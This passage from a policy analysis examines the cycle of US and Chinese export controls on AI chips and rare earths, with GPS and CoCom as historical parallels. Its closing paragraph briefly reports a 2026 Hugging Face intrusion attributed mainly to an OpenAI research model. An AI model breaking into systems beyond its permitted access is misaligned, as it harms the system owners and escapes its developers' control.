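Satellite navigation shows how such hedging can end. The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS), which became fully operational in 1995 and was free for anyone to use. Until May 2000, the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, causing position errors of up to 100 metres. It could also jam the signal in a war zone. Countries that relied on GPS for their ships, aircraft or missiles therefore depended on the United States' willingness to keep providing a usable signal.

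The European Commission proposed its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 1999. Its supporters wanted an aerospace industry and commercial income as well as independence, but President Jacques Chirac of France warned that Europe would become America's vassal without such projects. EU ministers approved Galileo in 2002 over the Pentagon's objections. It began offering services in December 2016, years late. By then it had cost about €10 billion, around three times the early estimates.

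China began its BeiDou programme in 1994. A retired Chinese officer later said that the army had lost track of two missiles during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996 and suspected that the Americans had interfered with GPS. No one has confirmed this. China also tried sharing a system, agreeing in 2003 to invest €200 million in Europe's Galileo, but Europe kept it out of the most sensitive work. China went on to expand BeiDou, which covered Asia and the Pacific by 2012 and the whole world by 2020. Press reports put BeiDou's cost at about $10 billion.

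The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, and in 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to do so. This was a stronger promise than a change of policy, because a later president could not reverse it by issuing an order. But the promise did not cover jamming, and by then Europe and China had already committed themselves to their own systems, which they kept building.

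The three satellite navigation systems are used together rather than dividing the world between them. The United States and the EU agreed in 2004 to make their civilian signals compatible, and the United States and China reached a similar understanding about GPS and BeiDou in 2017. Most smartphones now use several systems at once, which improves positioning, especially between tall buildings, where a phone may receive signals from only a few satellites in each system. The duplication that looks wasteful in Clayton and colleagues' model therefore has some value.

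AI will be harder to share in this way. Running an AI model costs money for every user, while a navigation satellite serves any number of users at no extra cost. AI models also fall behind faster. One that was among the best a year ago may already be far behind, while a ten-year-old navigation system can still be used to find a location. Open-weight models are closest to GPS, since a company can keep an American and a Chinese one on the same servers and switch between them.

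### What a complete split would cost

*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2023) simulates a world divided into a Western and an Eastern bloc. It assigns countries to blocs by how similar their foreign policies are and allows none to stay neutral. In one scenario, trade between the blocs becomes prohibitively expensive. In another, each bloc raises tariffs on the other by 32 percentage points, the estimated average increase if countries stopped cooperating on tariffs.

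In the simulation, unlike in ordinary trade models, countries learn from what they import. Suppose a country buys 60% of its inputs from suppliers with a productivity of 100 and 40% from suppliers with a productivity of 50, so its companies are exposed to ideas with an average quality of 80. If a split cuts off the first group, the average falls to 50, and the country's own productivity grows more slowly for years.

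Some regions lost up to 12% of their welfare, roughly what their people can afford to consume. The losses were largest in poorer regions, which had the most to learn from richer ones. Latin America lost significantly more if it joined the Eastern bloc than if it stayed in the Western one. Excluding the effect of learning, the losses were much smaller and varied less between regions.

A split limited to electronic equipment, the case closest to a separation of AI systems, cost between 0.4% and 1.9%. The figure for AI could be higher if the technology comes to matter in every industry. It could also be lower, because the simulation lets ideas travel only with traded goods, while a Brazilian engineer can learn from a Chinese model or an American paper without importing anything. The estimates also depend on the assumption that every country picks a side, which many governments are trying to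 avoid.

### Two blocs or a mixed middle

Most of the evidence so far suggests that a middle group of countries uses both suppliers. Joining the Chinese-led organisation has not required countries to give up American technology. Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership at its launch, eight months after his government announced a deal for up to $2 billion of Nvidia chips. Indonesia and Brazil are also founding members, and both still import American chips, although they are among the five countries that now need a licence under the November rule.

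Countries hedge differently with chips than with models. American suppliers dominate in chips, and Washington has sometimes made access conditional on keeping Chinese equipment or customers out. Countries have accepted these conditions because they have no good alternative. They can choose models more freely, because a downloaded file is hard for Washington or Beijing to police and switching to another model is fairly easy. The typical country between the two blocs may therefore end up with mostly American chips but models from both sides.

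Countries can hedge partly because Chinese chipmaking is weak. If Huawei could export chips in large numbers, more countries could refuse American conditions, but Washington would also have more reason to demand that its customers choose one supplier. China could make similar demands of countries that need its minerals or its next open-weight models. Closed blocs become more likely if both governments insist on exclusivity, and if software written for one side's chips will not run on the other's.

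Countries in the middle also give the United States and China ways round each other's restrictions, as Malaysian data centres did for Chinese developers, which makes any single restriction less damaging. But both governments have responded by extending their controls to those countries, the United States with the November 2026 rule and China with the rare-earth rule that it suspended in 2025. A country that hedges to stay out of the dispute can therefore prompt further restrictions.

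## What slows or reverses the cycle, and whether the cycle is the real cause

The United States and China sometimes loosen their controls, which gives a good test of the claimed cycle. If the two sides are only retaliating, trade should recover once a control ends, but if the cycle is real, buyers or their governments should stay wary of the old supplier. Since the summer of 2025, Washington has twice let an Nvidia chip back into China, and the two governments have agreed to a truce and held a series of summits.

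### Nvidia's two returns to China

In April 2025 the US government began requiring export licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion and eventually booked $4.5 billion. CSIS lists licensed H20 sales among the concessions the US made in June in return for rare earths, and Fortune (2025) reports that officials began granting licences in July and planned to take 15% of the proceeds.

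Sales did not recover. In late August, according to AlphaStreet, Nvidia told investors it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter but left them out of its forecast because of "geopolitical issues". *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, notes that Chinese officials and state media were by then warning companies not to rely on American chips.

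The second offer was much better, since the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. Trump announced the offer after meeting Xi in Busan, and in January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they had to pass through the United States so that Washington could collect a 25% tariff. It probably chose this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

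Nvidia's chip sales to China resumed slowly and then stopped. In February the company had licences to sell small quantities but had earned no revenue from them (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China*). Purchase orders arrived in March, according to RTTNews. By late August the first H200s had reached China, and The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reported that they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue. In the quarter to 25 October, licensed sales to China rose to $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. China had once supplied at least a fifth of data-centre revenue, a share that would have been worth more than $21 billion that quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips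 to China, but she did not explain why.

Beijing had already become the main obstacle. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so by the measure Epoch AI uses, those chips equal roughly two thirds of what Huawei will make in all of 2026:

600,000 / 880,000 ≈ 68%

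The figure of 600,000 chips may be too high. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the usual price, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of those chips as sales in that quarter.

Chinese companies were willing to buy from Nvidia again, and several of the largest had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, but their government stopped them from buying more. This decision could reflect damaged trust or a plan that Beijing would have followed anyway. Retaliation alone does not explain it, because Washington had already lifted the restriction on those buyers. China has wanted its own chip industry since 2014, yet Nvidia says it held 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. By 2026, the United States had shown that it would cut off supplies, and Huawei had a chip worth protecting from competition.

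### The Busan truce

Trump and Xi agreed their truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, three weeks after China issued its rare-earth package. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. China suspended the October package and most of its retaliatory tariffs. It also promised general licences, which cover many shipments, for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.

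The White House called this "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". Yet China kept its licensing system for the seven rare earths it had restricted in April 2025, and the American text does not mention the controls on AI chips. A year later the results were mixed:

| Commitment | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| US: suspend the affiliates rule | Kept, and extended to January 2027 |
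| China: suspend the October 2025 rare-earth package | Kept, and extended to January 2027 |
| China: make rare earths available to American users | Shipments far below their level before the 2025 trade war |
| China: buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans in 2026 | On course |
| China: buy $17 billion a year of other farm goods (added in May 2026) | Only a fraction delivered |

Both governments kept their formal suspensions, which are easy to check, but China was slower to release the goods. A former Chinese official quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) said the slowness was deliberate: "they won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once". Such small steps resemble the instalments Jervis suggested for building trust, but they also let a government keep most of its leverage for as long as the talks last.

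The truce slowed new controls. A 2026 CSIS analysis found that since Busan, Washington had in effect paused all export control actions that might affect China. That pause ended in November with the remote-access rule. Meanwhile, in January 2026, China imposed controls on Japan, which was outside the truce. In the first two months, Chinese exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43% and rare-earth shipments fell by 78%. Japanese firms process Chinese rare earths for American defence and chip companies, so a truce between Washington and Beijing does not protect all of America's supplies.

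Its short life is a bigger weakness. The original suspensions were due to lapse on 10 November 2026, and Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) describes fears that Chinese controls would return automatically. In September the two sides extended the suspensions by two months. Suppose an American magnet maker thinks each two-month renewal is 95% likely. Opening a rare-earth mine takes eight years, and the chance of the 48 consecutive renewals needed to cover that period is under 9%. The company should still pay for the mine or for some other source.

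### Tariff cuts and AI talks in 2026

The 2026 summits mostly dealt with goods that neither side regards as sensitive. At the Beijing summit in May, the two leaders created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and China approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records a promise to address American concerns about yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about Chinese limits on selling rare-earth processing equipment. It does not mention chips or AI.

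China and the United States agreed in Washington in September to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars, lists American farm goods, wood and cosmetics, and Chinese small appliances, toys and decorations. The two governments also arranged a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due in November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) also lists a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

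A consultant quoted by Ng thinks that starting with easy subjects such as farm trade can build trust for harder ones. The effect will probably be small, because even a hostile government would gladly swap lower tariffs on toys for lower tariffs on wood. A concession that a hostile government would resist making would be better evidence of good intentions. For example, China could let rare-earth shipments return to normal, which the White House was still requesting in September.

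The third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, coincided with the start of the American remote-access rule. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to set basic safeguards for AI, but gave no terms. Talks and restrictions now seem to have little effect on each other.

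### What holds the two governments back

Exporters lose money when their government restricts sales, so they lobby against the restrictions. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, spent months pressing for H200 sales before Washington allowed them. Slow licensing hurts companies too. When CSIS surveyed semiconductor and information technology companies in March 2026, 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days for a licence decision, and 54% said they had lost business because of delays.

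This brake weakens as restrictions are repeated. The H20 restriction cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in 2025 because the company had already made chips for Chinese customers who could no longer buy them. By November 2026, Nvidia's forecast included no licensed sales of these chips to China, so banning them again would not reduce its expected revenue. Nvidia can also sell scarce chips elsewhere, as it did with about $650 million of H20s in mid-2025. This is direct evidence, at least on the seller's side, for the fifth link in the claimed cycle, which is that restricting again costs less.

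Dependence on the other side's goods is a stronger restraint. In 2025 a shortage of rare earths twice helped bring American negotiators to a deal. The United States is now funding mines and processing plants, partly to avoid another such shortage, and China is funding chip production for the same reason. If both succeed, each will have less to fear from the other's reprisals. For now, fear of retaliation seems to affect which controls a government imposes more than whether it imposes any. Washington, for example, kept the affiliates rule suspended but went ahead with the remote-access rule.

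Weak enforcement slowed substitution, because Chinese buyers had less reason to put up with Huawei's software while smugglers could supply Nvidia servers at close to the American price. It also left loopholes for American officials to close, and closing them accounted for six of the nine American steps counted earlier.

### Controls as bargaining chips

American officials long insisted that export controls were not negotiable. According to CSIS, they changed a control only when the adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed. But in 2025 they restricted exports of ethane, which is used to make plastics and has no clear military importance, to put pressure on Beijing, and then lifted the restriction as part of a deal.

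The charges on Nvidia's sales are even harder to reconcile with a pure security motive, because a 25% tariff does not make an H200 any less useful to an army. If the chip is safe enough to sell to China, the earlier ban needs some other justification.

Officials can reasonably defend giving up a control in exchange for minerals. Rare earths go into fighter jets and missiles, so a government might sincerely believe that restoring the supply does more for national security than withholding a second-rate chip, even if withholding the chip also helps. This defence applies to the exchange of June 2025, but not to taking a share of Nvidia's proceeds.

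Whatever the motive for a control, trading it away for concessions gives each side a reason to impose more. Suppose a government loses 4 units by imposing a control, and the other side offers a concession worth 10 to have it removed. The government gains 6 overall, so it has good reason to find another control before the next talks. Its rival can reason the same way. Such trades also make allies warier. The Netherlands limited its sales of lithography machines at American urging, and CSIS thinks allies now worry that Washington will reverse course and leave them bearing the cost. On the other hand, the deals of June and October 2025 each ended a round of escalation, and the two governments could not have reached them without bargaining over controls. That bargaining may still have made later rounds more likely.

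### Self-reliance before the controls

The most serious alternative explanation is that both governments would have acted much as they did regardless of the other's controls. For China, FDD points to the national chip fund of 2014, the *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015 and a five-year plan for 2016–20 that promoted both integrated circuits and AI. All came well before the American chip controls of 2022, so in Richardson's terms China's *g* was already high.

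The size of the chip fund gives a rough idea of whether the controls added anything. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a 2025 article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, gives the amount raised in each round. China's economy grew too, by about half between 2014 and 2019 and by more than a third in the next five years, so the last column adjusts for that:

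| Round | Size (billion yuan) | Relative to China's economy (2014 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 | 100 |
| 2019 | 204 | about 96 |
| 2024 | 344 | about 118 |

Beijing's effort kept pace with the economy until 2019 and then grew faster. That fits the view that the controls of 2022 and 2023 accelerated an existing policy, which is also how CSIS reads the period. But three rounds of one fund are thin evidence. Local governments also spent heavily, and Beijing might have expanded the 2024 round because AI had become more important.

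American policy also had causes other than China's restrictions. Washington added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018 and 50 a year from 2019 to 2022. It then added 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Many of the companies added later had helped Russia evade export controls after it invaded Ukraine. Someone who saw only the totals could mistake the effects of that war for an escalating exchange between Washington and Beijing. Domestic politics adds pressure too. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, a US senator proposed ending China's normal trade status.

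Rivalry explains why both governments began restricting technology better than it explains the timing and targets of particular restrictions. It does not explain why China banned gallium one day after an American rule, why the rare-earth package came ten days after the affiliates rule, or why Washington restricted ethane. The cycle does not easily explain China's draft controls on AI exports or most American repairs. The two explanations can also combine, since a high *g* on both sides gives each more restrictions to respond to.

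### Whether the chip controls work

FDD, which defends the controls, argues that they slow China's progress, raise its costs and leave its developers with less computing power, which gives the United States time to deploy AI first. Defenders do not usually claim that the controls can stop China. FDD cites Chinese founders who say their main constraint is chips rather than money or engineers. It also treats smuggling as a sign that the controls work, because buyers would not pay a large markup for chips they could easily get.

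Critics of a near-total chip ban agree that China's military should not have the best American chips, but think such a ban does more harm than good. ITIF argues that chip companies need foreign sales to pay for the next generation of products, and that shutting Nvidia out sends its Chinese customers to Huawei. It would rather restrict chipmaking equipment, because a country cannot easily make chips without it.

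Later events contradicted parts of both arguments. ITIF relied on forecasts that Huawei's 910C would match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70% of the cost. DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60% as well, and much of the chip came from foreign factories. Lost revenue has also hurt Nvidia less than critics feared. Its data-centre sales rose by 110% in the year to October 2026 with hardly any licensed business in China, and the $4.5 billion charge for the H20 equals about 4% of one quarter's sales. FDD said smuggled chips arrived in small, irregular batches, but American prosecutors have since described one alleged scheme large enough to move about 40,000. FDD also predicted that Beijing would exploit any loosening by stockpiling American parts, but Beijing left most of the H200s in Hong Kong.

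The dispute is partly about two opposing effects. A ban gives Chinese companies a stronger motive to replace American technology, but it can also deprive them of the means to do so. A ban on chipmaking tools does both. A ban on finished chips brings Huawei customers without reducing its ability to make its own chips, though it does deprive Chinese AI developers of computing power. That is why ITIF can support controls on lithography machines while opposing controls on the H20 chip.

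Time matters as well. Suppose China could buy 50 units of computing power a year if sales were open. Under a ban it makes 10 units in the first year, and its output doubles every two years:

10 × 2^(*t* / 2) = 50, so *t* ≈ 4.6 years

For nearly five years, the ban leaves China with less computing power than it would have had without it. After that, the ban no longer holds China back, and the United States has lost both the sales and the leverage. If output doubles only every four years, the shortfall lasts more than nine years. Someone who expects AI to decide the military balance by 2030 should therefore value the controls more than someone who expects a contest lasting decades, even if they agree on the facts.

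So far the controls have preserved the American lead in chips much better than the lead in models. Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's by processing power, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Defenders of the controls can answer that computing power also determines how many people and agents can use a model. They can also argue that the gap might have closed altogether without the controls, though nobody can observe whether it would have.

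### What CoCom delayed and what it let through

The United States and its allies ran a similar system from 1949 to 1994. Members of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, met regularly in Paris to agree on technologies they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications and metalworking machines. CoCom was based on a gentlemen's agreement, not a treaty.

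*Hard Then, Harder Now* collects estimates of how much the embargo on the Soviet Union achieved. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control programme and so was assessing his own policy, judged in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Philip Hanson, a scholar of Soviet technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Soon after Mountain's estimate, the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits for weapons.

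The best-known leak came to light in 1987. American analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers, which made them harder for NATO to track. Investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union the milling machinery for such propellers, in breach of CoCom's rules.

The controls also spread, although American officials had wanted them to be selective. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives three reasons: the Soviet civilian and military economies were hard to separate, presidents used controls for other foreign policy aims, and politicians at home competed to look tough. In 1976 a Pentagon study known as the Bucy Report urged officials to control design and manufacturing knowledge as well as products. It suggested that even commercial computers should be controlled, because using them would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology.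 But members had shortened the control lists considerably in 1954 and 1958, when Western European governments wanted more trade.

CoCom's members expanded their export controls for decades with little fear of retaliation in kind, because the Soviet Union had nothing like China's hold on rare earths. A growing control list is therefore not by itself evidence that two governments are driving each other's restrictions.

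In other ways China is a harder target than the Soviet Union was. The Soviet Union obtained a good deal of Western technology but struggled to spread it through its economy, and that weakness may have kept it behind more than the embargo did. Chinese companies improve on what they acquire and sell the results abroad. China also trades far more with America's allies, who feel less threatened by it than Western Europe did by the Soviet army. Two to five years may therefore overstate how long chip controls can delay China. But making advanced chips now depends on a handful of companies, which gives Washington chokepoints that CoCom mostly lacked.

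### Ways out, and the link each would break

CSIS proposes that the two governments negotiate guardrails for export controls in general, instead of bargaining over one mineral or chip at a time. It suggests they negotiate how items get onto a control list, how companies get on and off the blacklists, how officials check end users, and how far each country's rules reach abroad. Other possible ways to slow or reverse the cycle include shorter lists, expiry dates, mutual limits and protected talks on safety.

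Shorter control lists would reduce substitution. If a ban covered only a few military technologies, most Chinese companies' supplies would look safe, so fewer industries would build replacements. But CoCom's history suggests that the lists would grow again unless something kept them short, and general-purpose AI makes it hard to say which technologies are military.

Published criteria would help with trust. They would give a company on the Entity List a reason to change its behaviour, because it would know what put it there and how to get off. Without that knowledge, it can only look for other suppliers. Clear thresholds also let the other government see that a rule targets something specific, which it could not see from the private letter that shut down Anthropic's models. But companies design products to fall just below the thresholds, as Nvidia did with the H20, and officials then tighten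 the rule.

The suspensions in the Busan truce lapse unless both sides renew them, while the American law behind the controls gives the president powers with no expiry date, so restrictions return if nobody acts. Reversing this default would mean ending each control after, say, three years unless officials justified it again. That would act on the first link of the cycle by making restrictions harder to keep. It would also make controls less useful as bargaining chips, since lifting a control is a smaller concession if it is about to end anyway. Officials might still renew every control, as Congress has done each year with its limits on NASA's work with China.

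Reciprocal limits would tie one side's restraint to the other's. For example, Washington might add no new chip controls as long as Beijing lets rare earths flow at an agreed rate. Such a deal could fail over disputes like the one about the affiliates rule, which Washington saw as a fix to existing controls and Beijing saw as a broken promise. Negotiators would have to specify in any agreement whether such fixes count as new restrictions. They would also have to decide how to weigh supplies of rare earths such as dysprosium against access to AI chips.

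Verification could make either kind of deal easier to trust. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre and confirm that they have not moved, which would address smuggling. It would be much harder to tell whether the chips are being used for civilian or military work. China has a similar problem, since it wants to keep its rare earths out of foreign weapons but cannot track every magnet. If both governments were willing, each could let the other inspect companies on its territory in exchange for the same access.

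Safety exchanges are the least ambitious way out of the cycle and the only one the two governments have started. The incident channel agreed in September could matter in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which OpenAI traced mainly to one of its own research models. If the model had broken into a Chinese company's systems, officials in Beijing might have mistaken an accident for an attack. To be dependable, such talks need a clear legal exemption for the researchers involved and protection from the trade dispute, so that neither side cancels them over a chip rule. They would help each government understand the other's intentions, but they would not give a Chinese buyer any reason to trust an American chip supplier.
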